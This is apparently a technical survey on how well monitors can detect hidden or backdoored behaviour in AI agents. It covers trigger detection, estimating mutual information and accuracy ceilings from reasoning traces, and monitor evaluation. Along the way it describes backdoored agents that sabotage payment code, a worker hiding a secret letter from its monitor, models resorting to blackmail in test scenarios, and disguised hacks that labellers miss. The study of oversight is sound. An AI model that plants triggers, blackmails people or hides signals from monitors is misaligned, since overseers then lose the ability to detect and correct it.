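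Part of the result still holds if the evaluator already knows how harmful a trigger case is, or assumes the worst. The evaluator then only needs to estimate how often the trigger occurs in deployment. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, this takes ln(2/η)/(2γ²t²) deployment cases, or about 1,020 with the same probe. With a poor probe (γ = 0.1), it takes about 74,000.

However, an evaluator who has deployment cases could also run the system on them and score the outputs. Scoring about 740 cases would give the same precision without a probe. Most of the improvement over the black-box limit therefore comes from access to deployment cases rather than to the network's internals. The probe is still useful when outputs are hard to score, which may be true of outputs with subtle security flaws.

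### Must the internals reveal a trigger?

All of this assumes that γ is above zero. A trigger that changes the output must change the computation somewhere, but perhaps no one can read that change. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this question as a game. An attacker starts with a function that answers yes or no, then receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives a complete description of either the original function, paired with a random input, or the altered function, paired with its trigger, and has to say which pair it is.

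A defender with unlimited computing power can use the function's outputs on other inputs to predict its output on this one, then compare the prediction with the actual output. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the method reliable. The chance of failure is on the order of dε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker altered and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of this type can produce every possible pattern of outputs. If d is 1,000 and the attacker altered one input in a million, the defender fails in roughly 0.1% of games. If the attacker altered one in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing.

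For defenders with realistic limits on computing power, the type of function matters a great deal. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that takes no longer than evaluating one tree. For general circuits, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists. Complete access to the internals therefore does not guarantee a usable probe. A large neural network is probably more like a general circuit than a small decision tree, but ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble a network as the proof does, so the size of γ for real models is an empirical question.

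### Worst cases and typical systems

Outside its trigger, Srivastava's unsafe system is exactly as likely to misbehave as the safe one. Real failures often give some warning, because a query that usually gets a safe answer may get a harmful one in a small fraction of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this fraction for each query in a test set. They found that the largest fractions rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so they fitted a line to the ten largest (on a transformed scale) and extended it. They used 900 test queries to forecast the highest fraction among 90,000, and were within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

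This is consistent with the black-box bounds. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their method needs the probability of failure to rise gradually from query to query. A coding agent that is always honest except when working on payment software would give their method nothing to extrapolate from.

Some methods use the model itself to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to sample. In experiments on small language models, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, got better estimates by searching for inputs that lead to the rare output than by extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both methods beat plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for probabilities between 1 in 100,000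 and 1 in a billion, the search often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero, which is falsely reassuring in the same way as 1,000 clean tests. An existing activation-based method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten steps. Their method was usually less biased, but the models had at most four layers, and the event was a single next word, whereas nobody can yet specify an event like "the agent sabotages the payment system" that precisely.

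### A ceiling belongs to a distribution of cases

Although Srivastava calls the trigger a latent context, it is a property of the prompt. A monitor that watches the agent at the bank sees both the payment software and the flawed code, which by assumption a safe agent would never write, so the ceiling for that monitor could be 100%. The black-box bounds limit what an evaluator can learn from tests before deployment, but they do not show that the evidence in deployment lacks the answer. In Xu's data-leak task, the answer was missing because a fair coin gave the replies the same distribution with and without a leak, so no number of single replies of that kind would have helped.

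Suppose the agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an ideal evaluator has to decide which. With 1,000 random tests, the best possible accuracy is 54.8%. With ten random cases from the bank, it is 94.6%. The agent, input channels and attribute are the same in both, but the mix of cases is different. A detection ceiling therefore can't be interpreted without the distribution of cases, just as precision can't be interpreted without the base rate.

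The same dependence affects the measured performance of real monitors. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (November 2026) reported that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the evaluators generated the test cases. Using any such figure as evidence about deployment requires a separate argument that the test cases resemble the real ones. How to make that argument convincing is an open problem, according to Griffin, Makins and colleagues' *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026).

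## How well can mutual information be estimated?

The worked examples so far used known probabilities. For real transcripts, a researcher has only a sample, perhaps a few thousand prompts, chains of thought and outputs. Several families of estimators can estimate mutual information from such a sample. Many of them are designed to underestimate it, so their results can't be used as an upper limit on what a monitor can detect.

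### Counting and nearest neighbours

The simplest estimator fills in a table of counts and treats the observed shares as the true probabilities. It works well for the 1,000 submissions in the hardcoding table, which has only four cells. It tends to overestimate because it counts chance differences between the rows as information, but with this much data the overestimate averages only about 0.0007 bits.

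Counting fails on full text. If no two of the 1,000 chains of thought are identical, each one gets its own column with a single submission in it, so knowing the column leaves no uncertainty about the label. The estimate is therefore 0.722 bits, the maximum possible for this attribute, and it would be the same if the labels were shuffled at random.

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this by using closeness instead of exact repetition. They need each text as a list of numbers, such as an embedding, which a language model computes to represent the text's content. The standard method comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, and people call it KSG after their initials. To estimate the information between reasoning Z and output O from N submissions, it works as follows:

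1. For each submission, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. Two submissions count as close only if both their reasoning and their outputs are close.
2. Count the submissions whose reasoning lies within that distance, whatever their outputs (n_Z). Then count those whose outputs lie within it, whatever their reasoning (n_O).
3. Compute ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(n_Z + 1) − ψ(n_O + 1) for each submission and average the results.

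Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Suppose N = 1,000 and k = 3. If about 50 submissions are within range on reasoning alone and 50 on output alone, the result is close to zero, because about three submissions would be within range on both if the variables were independent. If only 10 are within range on each, the result is 3.1 nats. One could instead estimate the entropies of Z, O and the pair separately, but *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) notes that the errors of the three estimates would probably not cancel. KSG reduces this problem by using the same distance throughout.

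*Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) proved that KSG converges to the true value as the sample grows, but convergence can be extremely slow. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) reports that the known bound on the bias shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where d is the total number of dimensions. With ten dimensions for the reasoning and ten for the output, halving that bound takes about a million times as much data, and text embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The same paper extends the nearest-neighbour approach to conditional information and to mixtures of continuous and discrete variables, which is what I(Y; Z | X) requires when Y is a yes-or-no attribute.

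### Telling true pairs from shuffled ones

Another family trains a neural network, called a critic, to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. A true pair is a chain of thought with the output that followed it, and a shuffled pair combines the reasoning from one submission with the output from another. If reasoning and output carry no information about each other, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution and no critic can succeed. For any critic f,

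I(Z; O) ≥ E_true[f] − ln E_shuffled[e^f]

This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, and an estimator called MINE trains a network to maximize its right-hand side. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the inequality holds for true averages, but MINE's sample estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The second average also depends heavily on rare shuffled pairs that happen to match well, and a sample may contain none of them.

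InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), is more stable. The original argument that it gives a lower bound on mutual information used an approximation, and Poole and colleagues proved it without one. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) analyses InfoNCE as a classification problem, which gives a shorter derivation.

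1. Take one output o and line up K chains of thought, z₁ to z_K. One of them, in a random position T, is the reasoning that preceded o. The others come from unrelated submissions.
2. The critic gives each candidate a positive score s(z, o). A candidate's share of the total score, qᵢ = s(zᵢ, o) / Σⱼ s(zⱼ, o), is the critic's probability that it is the true one.
3. The loss is the average of −ln q_T. No guesser can have an average loss below the uncertainty that remains about T once the line-up is visible. The uncertainty beforehand was ln K, so ln K − loss is at most the information that the line-up carries about T.
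4. That information is an average of KL divergences, each from the distribution of line-ups with a known T to the distribution of line-ups overall. Replacing the overall distribution with any other can only raise this average. Replace it with line-ups in which o is unrelated to all K candidates.
5. A line-up with a known T differs from one of these only in the pair (z_T, o), which is a true pair instead of a shuffled one. The KL divergence from true pairs to shuffled pairs is, by definition, I(Z; O).

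Therefore ln K − loss ≤ I(Z; O). Written out, the left-hand side is the InfoNCE estimate:

I_NCE = E[ ln ( s(z_T, o) / ((1/K) Σⱼ s(zⱼ, o)) ) ]

The loss can't be negative, so an InfoNCE estimate with K candidates can't exceed ln K. The limit is 2.77 nats with 16 candidates and 4.85 nats, or 7 bits, with 128. A critic that always picks the right candidate with certainty gives an estimate of exactly ln K, however much information the texts share.

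InfoNCE also underestimates mutual information when the true value is within this limit. Ryu and colleagues show that when the true value is 2 bits, the estimate can be at most 1.19 bits with K = 4, although the limit is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and at most 1.93 bits with K = 64. This is because the line-up measures a different quantity, which approaches mutual information only as K grows. Ryu and colleagues propose giving the critic one more option, "none of these". This fixes the scale of the scores, so each score estimates how many times more probable a pair is among true pairs than among shuffled ones. Averaging the logarithm of the score over true pairs gives an estimate of mutual information that has much less bias but is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

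If the unrelated candidates come from other prompts, the critic can match reasoning to output by topic alone, and the estimate includes information that the prompt already supplied. Estimating the conditional information I(Z; O | X) requires all the candidates to come from the same prompt.

### What a finite sample can certify

A bigger line-up or a better critic does not remove the underlying difficulty. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) considers methods that produce a high-confidence lower bound without making assumptions about the distributions. In one version, even when the researcher knows the distribution of true pairs exactly, no such method can reliably give a bound above ln N from N samples of shuffled pairs.

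The proof alters the shuffled distribution so that each draw has a 1/N chance of being replaced with a true pair. Every pair is then at least 1/N times as probable as it is among true pairs, so the KL divergence from the true distribution to the altered one is at most ln N. At least a quarter of the time, N draws from the altered distribution include no replacements, and in that case they are distributed exactly like draws from the original. A method with 99% confidence can report more than ln N on at most 1% of samples from the altered distribution, so it must report ln N or less on at least 96% of samples from the original.

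Under this limit, certifying 20 nats takes at least 485 million samples. McAllester and Stratos prove a looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 for methods that use only a sample of true pairs. Under their limit, certifying 20 nats takes at least about 1,800 samples, though that many may not be enough. Under both limits, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the amount of information to be certified.

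The InfoNCE limit matters little for a yes-or-no attribute, which carries at most 0.693 nats, because the limit with 16 candidates is four times that. For the 0.211 bits in the hardcoding table, InfoNCE with 16 candidates can give an estimate of up to 0.197 bits, which is probably close enough for most purposes. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), which applies InfoNCE to physics, also finds the limit harmless because the quantities it estimates are at most a few bits.

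The limits do matter when estimating the information that whole texts share. McAllester and Stratos estimate that pairs of related news articles share about 120 bits, or 83 nats. Certifying that much information would take at least 10¹⁷ pairs, even under the looser limit.

### Models of the data

That estimate of 120 bits came from a method without guarantees. Mutual information is a difference of entropies, I(Z; O) = H(O) − H(O | Z). McAllester and Stratos train one model to predict O without Z and another to predict O from Z, then subtract the second model's log loss from the first's. This approach suits chains of thought because language models already assign probabilities to text. Each loss overestimates the corresponding entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low.

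In their test, the true information between two sets of 128 correlated bell-curve variables was 4.13, 18.41 and 106.29 nats in three cases. The difference of entropies gave estimates of 4.19, 18.38 and 104.18. InfoNCE, with batches of 128, gave 2.73, 4.82 and 4.85, and MINE gave 2.57, 9.38 and 34.56. The comparison overstates the accuracy of every method, because the researchers tuned each one's settings to get as close as possible to the known answer. It overstates the accuracy of the difference of entropies most, because that method's models assumed a bell curve or something similar.

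Nobody knows the true mutual information for real text. Besides the news articles, McAllester and Stratos tested English sentences paired with their German translations and estimated about 55 bits. For shuffled pairs, whose true value should be about zero, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. An error of two or three bits is small relative to an estimate of 120 bits, but it is larger than the one bit that a yes-or-no attribute can carry at most.

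Diffusion models offer a newer version of this idea. Such a model learns to remove noise from data. An estimator called MINDE trains one to denoise Z both with and without access to O. The more O changes the denoising, the more information the two share. In the simplest case, the estimate is

½ ∫ E‖s(z_t, t | o) − s(z_t, t)‖² dt

where z_t is the noisy data at noise level t, and s is the direction in which the network would adjust it.

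### A ceiling needs an upper bound

Reasoning that leaves an ideal monitor 90% sure of a balanced attribute in every case carries 0.368 nats of information about it. If a researcher using a critic estimates only 0.1 nats and puts that figure into the uplift bound √(I/2), the resulting accuracy ceiling is about 72%, which is 18 percentage points below what the ideal monitor achieves. A ceiling on accuracy requires an upper bound on the information, but the critic's estimate is a lower bound.

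An upper bound on I(Y; Z) requires a lower bound on H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing Z. Training a classifier to predict Y from Z gives only an upper bound on H(Y | Z). If the classifier's log loss on new cases averages 0.4 nats, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.4 nats, but it could be zero, because a better classifier might reduce the loss to zero.

More data of the same kind doesn't help when texts never repeat. Suppose 1,000 different chains of thought each have a yes-or-no label. If a coin flip decided each label, the texts carry no information about the labels. But a fixed, completely irregular rule (encryption is a realistic example) could also have determined each label from the exact wording, in which case the texts carry a full bit about each label. The 1,000 labels look the same either way, so an upper bound that holds without assumptions must allow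 for the full bit. McAllester and Stratos similarly remark that a lower bound on the entropy of text would amount to a proof that no model, however intelligent, could predict the text better than that bound allows.

There are two ways around this. One is to produce repeats. An overseer who can rerun the model many times from the same reasoning can estimate the remaining uncertainty, and so the monitor's ceiling, directly. The other is to use known probabilities. For a language model, the probability p(o | z) of each output after each chain of thought is available. Poole and colleagues give an upper bound for this case:

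I(Z; O) ≤ E[ ln ( p(oᵢ | zᵢ) / ((1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} p(oᵢ | zⱼ)) ) ]

This upper bound becomes a lower bound if the denominator averages over all K candidates, including the true pair, instead of the K − 1 others. The true value lies between the two bounds, but they can be far apart. For example, if an output has a log-probability of −50 nats after its own reasoning and −120 nats after each of 15 others, the upper-bound formula gives 70 nats and the lower-bound formula gives 2.77 nats.

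An upper bound on the information that the reasoning contains about the output is also an upper bound on the information it contains about any attribute that depends only on the prompt and the output. A yes-or-no attribute has at most one bit of information, so this bound is useful only when the reasoning contains almost no information about the output.

### A protocol for high-dimensional data

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that network critics can be reliable with little data if the two variables are related through only a few underlying factors. Their main test starts with ten pairs of correlated factors that share 4 bits in total. Fixed random networks then expand each variable's ten factors into 500 dimensions. Their protocol recovers roughly the right value from 256 samples, fewer than the number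 of dimensions.

The protocol has three main parts:

- **When to stop training.** A critic that trains too long memorises its data, and its estimate on that data keeps rising past the truth. The researchers also track the estimate on held-out data, find the point where it peaks, and report the training estimate from that point.
- **How large a critic to use.** They increase the number of dimensions the critic uses to summarise each variable until the estimate stops rising.
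- **Whether there is enough data.** They split the sample into two, three and up to ten parts and repeat the estimate on each part. If the results change in a straight line with the number of parts, they extend the line to infinite data and report that value with an interval. If the results follow a curve, they report failure.

The assumption about underlying factors is essential. With the same 4 bits spread over 100 factors, an estimate from about 100,000 samples recovered only part of the information. With 500 factors, each pair carried 0.008 bits, and the estimate stayed far below the true value.

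They also tested pairs of noisy images of handwritten digits. The two images in each pair shared only the digit they showed, so the true mutual information was log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, and its checks suggested that it would underestimate with fewer than about 4,000. On colour photographs, the estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at around 100,000 samples. When the researchers built the critic on top of a pretrained image network, the estimates settled quickly.

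These checks show whether the sample is too small for the critic, but they may miss information that the critic cannot extract. For the scrambled two-digit note, a critic limited to one digit would give an estimate of about zero for every part of the data and every sample size. The estimates would lie on a straight line, and the protocol would report zero with a narrow interval. The final value also isn't a guaranteed lower bound, because it is taken from the training data.

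### The July 2026 benchmark

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared seven estimators on data whose true mutual information was known. One set of tests used artificial distributions with 0 to 10 nats of mutual information, some of them passed through networks that distort the variables without destroying information. The other set used pairs of real images. The two images either came from the same class, so that the information they shared was the information in the class label, or had linked brightness.

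The table shows the errors for image pairs that share one of ten classes, where the true mutual information is about 2.3 nats. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. WKL is another nearest-neighbour method, and NWJ is closely related to MINE. One version of MINDE denoises one variable given the other, and the second version denoises both together.

| Estimator | MNIST pixels | CIFAR-10, 16-number embeddings | CIFAR-10, 512-number embeddings |
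|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Too slow | 0.00 | Too slow |
| WKL | Too slow | 2.30 | Too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE, one variable | 0.51 | 0.12 | Unstable |
| MINDE, both variables | Unstable | 6.50 | Unstable |

WKL's error on the short embeddings equalled the true mutual information at every level tested, as it would if its estimate were always zero. MINDE's two-variable version was off by about 4 nats even when the images shared no information. Neural network critics failed completely on the raw pixels of the colour photographs but were almost perfect once another network had compressed them.

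No method was best in every test. On artificial data with few dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the network critics, especially when the mutual information was high, and needed far less computing. The diffusion models did better on data with many dimensions and high mutual information. In one 64-dimensional test, the one-variable version of MINDE estimated about 100 nats when the true value was 128. But its estimate fell to about 50 when the researchers reshaped each variable from a bell curve to a flat distribution, which leaves the true value unchanged.

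Foresti and colleagues also stress that some data produce unreliable estimates whatever the method, because a few rare cases supply most of the information. Monitoring for rare misbehaviour has this problem. At a base rate of 1%, the mutual information in the hardcoding example is 0.016 bits, and most of it comes from the roughly 6 submissions in 1,000 that are hacks and mention hardcoding. Even if a researcher knew every probability exactly and only had to average the information over 1,000 submissions, the standard error would be about 0.009 bits. Reducing it to 0.003 bits takes about 10,000 submissions.

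### How far the results carry over to text

The tests in the 2025 protocol and the 2026 benchmark did not use text. Ryu and colleagues, however, included embeddings of film reviews, which they paired by class, as others do with images. On these embeddings, their corrected version of InfoNCE stayed closest to the true values, between 2 and 10 bits. Such tests show that an estimator can recover a broad class label from an embedding, but they provide little evidence about whether it could detect a detail such as the single ampersand that determines whether a C++ program copies a matrix.

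Compressing text before estimating mutual information also carries a risk. An embedding may contain much less information about the attribute than the text does if the embedding model wasn't trained to preserve the relevant detail. For example, two chains of thought that differ only in whether they say "copy" or "reference" could have nearly identical embeddings. The estimate would then be close to zero, even though the text reveals the attribute.

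Information about one attribute is probably easier to estimate than information between whole texts. A yes-or-no attribute may depend on only a few features of the reasoning, and the 2025 protocol works in that situation. The dozens of bits that reasoning shares with a long program probably come from many separate choices of structure and wording. This case resembles the tests with 100 or 500 underlying factors, where the protocol failed.

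### Bounded alternatives

Large values of mutual information are hard to estimate because KL divergence has no maximum, so some researchers replace it. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another. This requires a definition of distance between data points, and text has no obvious one.

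In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use TVD-MI, the total variation distance between true pairs and shuffled pairs, which can't exceed 1. They also extend McAllester and Stratos's argument to this measure. With 1,000 samples and an allowance of one percentage point for unlucky samples, an assumption-free method can certify at most about 19 nats of mutual information, however much there is. The corresponding limit for TVD-MI is 0.999999995, so the sample size hardly restricts what one can certify.

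Estimating TVD-MI takes only a yes-or-no test. Robertson and Koyejo show a language model two texts and ask whether they come from the same source. The true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate, minus 1, is a lower bound on TVD-MI. If this comes to 0.80 on 1,000 true and 1,000 shuffled pairs, then with 95% confidence TVD-MI is at least 0.71, whatever the distributions are. But TVD-MI barely distinguishes between strong relationships. Two texts that share exactly 10 bits score 0.999, and two that share 100 bits score almost 1.

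That loss is unimportant for a yes-or-no attribute, and TVD-MI gives a tighter bound on uplift than mutual information does. The uplift proof bounds uplift by the average total variation distance between the attribute's probabilities before and after reading the reasoning, which is exactly the TVD-MI between reasoning and attribute. The proof's later steps weaken this bound. In the hardcoding table, the true uplift is 8 percentage points. TVD-MI is 0.176, which limits the uplift to at most 17.6 points, while mutual information gives a limit of 27.

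Robertson and Koyejo tested their method on ten kinds of text task, including translation, summaries and peer reviews. About 30 AI agents with different instructions did each task, some faithfully and some deceptively or lazily. The same-source question separated pairs of faithful responses from pairs with one bad response with an average AUROC of 0.73. The same language model averaged 0.66 when asked to judge quality with a reference text. On peer reviews, the same-source question did little better than chance, at 0.54. After superficial alterations to one set of summaries, such as changing the case of every fifth letter, the same-source question still scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while a difference-of-entropies estimate scored between 0.55 and 0.62. Part of that gap may come from the use of different models, since GPT-4o-mini answered the same-source question and Llama 3.3 70B supplied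 the entropies. Robertson and Koyejo did not test agents that add shared but useless detail to look informative.

TVD-MI does not solve the problem of direction, because a language model that misses a connection between two texts lowers the estimate, as a weak critic does with InfoNCE. If texts never repeat, labels from coin flips also still look the same as labels from an irregular rule, even though the total variation distance between the evidence in good cases and the evidence in bad cases is 0 for the coin and 1 for the rule.

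## How can a ceiling, or the gain from an added input, be measured?

An overseer can estimate a detection ceiling without estimating mutual information. The ceiling on accuracy is one minus the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve with the given inputs. The accuracy of the best monitor so far is a lower bound on the ceiling, and repeated labels for the same evidence can give an upper estimate.

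### The best monitor so far

If a monitor is right about 84% of 2,000 new cases, the ceiling is at least about 84%, give or take 1.6 percentage points for sampling error. The monitor can also be a person. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability by a human as a lower bound on monitorability in general.

The 2,000 cases have to be new to the monitor. An overseer who tries 50 equally good monitors on them and reports the best score may overstate that monitor's performance by almost 2 points, because its score was partly luck. Scoring that monitor again on fresh cases removes this error.

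*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tasks in which the true probability of every answer can be calculated. In one task, an AI worker gives each report a file name containing 16 letters, and the monitor must decide whether the worker hid a secret letter there. The worker does so half the time, at a position that depends on the type of report. When the worker is honest, the letter at that position still matches the secret one by chance in 1 of 26 cases. Even the best monitor that knows the secret letter and the position therefore errs in 1 of 52 cases, so the ceiling on accuracy is 98.1%. The ceiling falls to 92.6% if the monitor knows only a range of four letters that contains the secret one, and to 85.5% if the range is eight letters.

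Agents that could look up the test labels sometimes scored 100%, above the ceiling. When Dai and colleagues scored the same answers against the true probabilities, the average accuracy was below the ceiling, which it cannot exceed. A score well above a known ceiling is therefore a sign of a leak. Agents and simple classifiers without access to the labels could fall well short of a high ceiling. In the two other tasks, on peer review and credit risk, they fell furthest short when the ceiling was highest.

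### Repeated and graded labels

Suppose the true probabilities that three submissions are hacks, given the evidence, are 95%, 60% and 10%. The best possible monitor errs on them with probabilities of 5%, 40% and 10%, so the Bayes error is the average, 18.3%, and the ceiling is 81.7%. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, turned this into an estimator:

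Bayes error ≈ average over cases of min(p, 1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the attribute given the evidence. The estimator uses p rather than the evidence, so the length or complexity of a transcript causes no difficulty. With exact probabilities for 1,000 cases, the estimate is within 2.1 points of the truth with 95% confidence.

Nobody has exact probabilities for real transcripts, but an overseer can estimate each p as the share of a transcript's labels that are "hack". In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that the resulting estimate of the Bayes error is never too high on average, so the estimated ceiling tends to be too high. With m labels per case, the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/m for clear-cut cases, but only as 1/√m for cases close to 50:50. For a set of 10,000 images with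 about 50 labels each, the earlier upper bound on the bias was 56 points, and theirs is 0.28 points because nearly all the images are clear-cut.

The proof assumes that each label is a fresh draw from the true probabilities, but people's opinions are not such draws. In the same image set, the labellers saw shrunken pictures, whereas the original labels in effect came from full-sized ones. The labellers' disagreements implied a Bayes error well above the 0.05% error rate that a network had already achieved, so the estimated accuracy ceiling was too low. The same could easily happen if an overseer asked reviewers, or language models, how likely each transcript is to contain a hack, because their doubts may reflect their own limitations more than any gap in the evidence.

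Adjusting such graded labels to match the observed frequencies isn't enough to make the estimate correct. If half of all cases are hacks, a reviewer who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, yet the estimator gives a ceiling of 50% even if every case can be decided from the evidence. One method of adjustment, isotonic calibration, fits the probabilities to one true label per case while preserving their ranking. Ushio and colleagues show that with this method the estimate converges to the right answer if the reviewers rank the cases correctly.

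Older methods estimate the Bayes error from the evidence and ordinary labels, usually by checking whether similar cases have the same label. They need a lot of data even when there are very few features. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, found that the best method they tested needed at least 1,000 samples per class to give a 95% confidence range narrower than 5 points, and 2,500 with only four features. Dai and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour estimates of the Bayes error were often too high on the peer review and credit tasks, even with 4,000 samples. Overestimating the Bayes error makes the ceiling look too low, so these methods don't provide a safe upper bound on detection.

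### Resampling the output

For reasoning traces, the monitored model itself can supply the repeated labels. The ideal monitor of Anwar and colleagues averages over the outputs that might follow a given trace, which translates directly into a procedure:

1. Take a prompt and a chain of thought that the model wrote for it.
2. Keep both fixed and have the model write the output many times, with the same settings as in normal use.
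3. Label each output and record the share of the commoner label.
4. Do the same for many prompts and traces, and average the shares.

If 7 of 10 outputs generated from a trace cheat, a monitor that reads only the trace can't classify them with more than about 70% accuracy. If a second trace leads to honest code every time, its ceiling is 100%, and the average ceiling for the two traces is 85%.

The same data show how much the reasoning adds to the prompt. Suppose a prompt leads to four equally likely reasoning traces, after which the model cheats in 100%, 90%, 10% and 0% of its outputs. Overall it cheats half the time, so a monitor that has only the prompt can't beat 50% accuracy. A monitor that also has the reasoning can reach (100 + 90 + 90 + 100)/4 = 95%, an uplift of 45 points.

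Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling to study what drives a model's decisions. In a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, they cut the reasoning at each sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and had a language model judge each result. In another experiment, they took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint drew the model towards a wrong answer, and for each chose a chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first part of this reasoning. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. A ceiling estimated by resampling includes the evidence in this gradual shift, which an ideal monitor could use to predict the answer even though a human reader might see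 nothing odd in any one sentence.

A ceiling should be measured on reasoning traces the model generated itself, because one measured on edited traces may not apply to natural reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted into the reasoning had much smaller effects than sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced.

Resampling also requires an attribute that someone can determine from the prompt and output, which excludes whether a hint influenced a particular answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that rerunning the model without the hint can't settle this for a single response, because random sampling could have changed the answer anyway. For an agent, the overseer also has to restore the files and accounts to the same state before every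 rerun.

### Small samples and imperfect labels

The procedure always takes the larger share, so it counts chance imbalances as predictability. With a single output per trace, the larger share is always 100%. The next table gives the average estimate for two kinds of trace.

| Outputs per trace | Model cheats 50% of the time | Model cheats 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 71.2% |
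| 100 | 54.0% | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% | 70.0% |

Adding more traces doesn't reduce this bias, since every trace has it. The bias can also produce apparent uplift when the true uplift is zero. Suppose the model cheats half the time regardless of what it writes in its reasoning, and an overseer collects 10 outputs for each of 100 traces from one prompt. The estimated ceiling with the reasoning averages 62.3%. The estimate for the prompt alone, which pools all 1,000 outputs, averages 51.3%, so the reasoning seems to add 11 points when it adds none.

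Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if someone supplies the more common label for each case. An overseer can approximate this by using one batch of outputs to choose the label and a fresh batch to score it. This estimate is too low on average, because the first batch sometimes leads to the wrong label. With two batches of 10, it averages 66.0% for the trace with 70% cheating and exactly 50% for the evenly split one. The true ceiling lies between the averages from the two methods, so reporting both gives a range for it.

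Bürger and colleagues split their samples for a related reason. They measured how much a detail in the prompt, such as a patient's sex, changed a model's answers, and kept only cases with an effect above 8 points. Chance can inflate the measured effects in cases selected this way, so they used 1,000 samples per condition to choose the cases and another 1,000 to measure them. With only 100 samples per condition, an apparent effect of 8 points can arise by chance up to 14% of the time, compared with about 0.02% with 1,000.

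This takes a lot of computing. Their full plan for one medical dataset would have required 23 million chains of thought, so they dropped unpromising cases after a smaller first round, which usually cut the computing by a factor of two to five. An overseer estimating a ceiling could reduce computing in a similar way by concentrating on traces whose outputs split almost evenly between cheating and not cheating. If the model cheats 90% of the time after a trace, an estimate from just ten outputs overstates the ceiling by less than a hundredth of a percentage point on average.

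The labeller matters as much as the number of samples, because the procedure estimates the ceiling for predicting the labeller's verdict. Random mistakes make the ceiling look too low. If the labeller gets 10% of outputs wrong at random, a trace that always leads to cheating scores 90% instead of 100%. Consistent mistakes can make it look too high. Suppose a trace leads to a disguised hack half the time and honest code the other half, and the labeller marks both as honest. All the labels then agree and the estimate is 100%, although the true ceiling is 50%.

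Hidden tests or human checks can expose such mistakes. Bürger and colleagues had a language model judge whether reasoning used a given detail, and its judgements matched 93% to 95% of their own labels on three datasets. Even so, if a labeller makes random mistakes 5% to 7% of the time, the estimated ceiling can be off by 5 points or more.

### Comparing log loss

Such resampling is seldom possible with server logs and activations, because the overseer can't draw many new labels for the same log. A practical alternative is to train two monitors that differ only in whether they receive the new input, and compare their log loss on held-out cases.

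Suppose the monitor without the logs has a loss of 0.40 nats and the monitor with them has 0.31. A monitor would get the same losses by always giving the correct answer a probability of 67% or 73%, respectively. The difference of 0.09 nats estimates how much usable information the logs add for this class of monitor, assuming that training brought both monitors about equally close to the best in the class.

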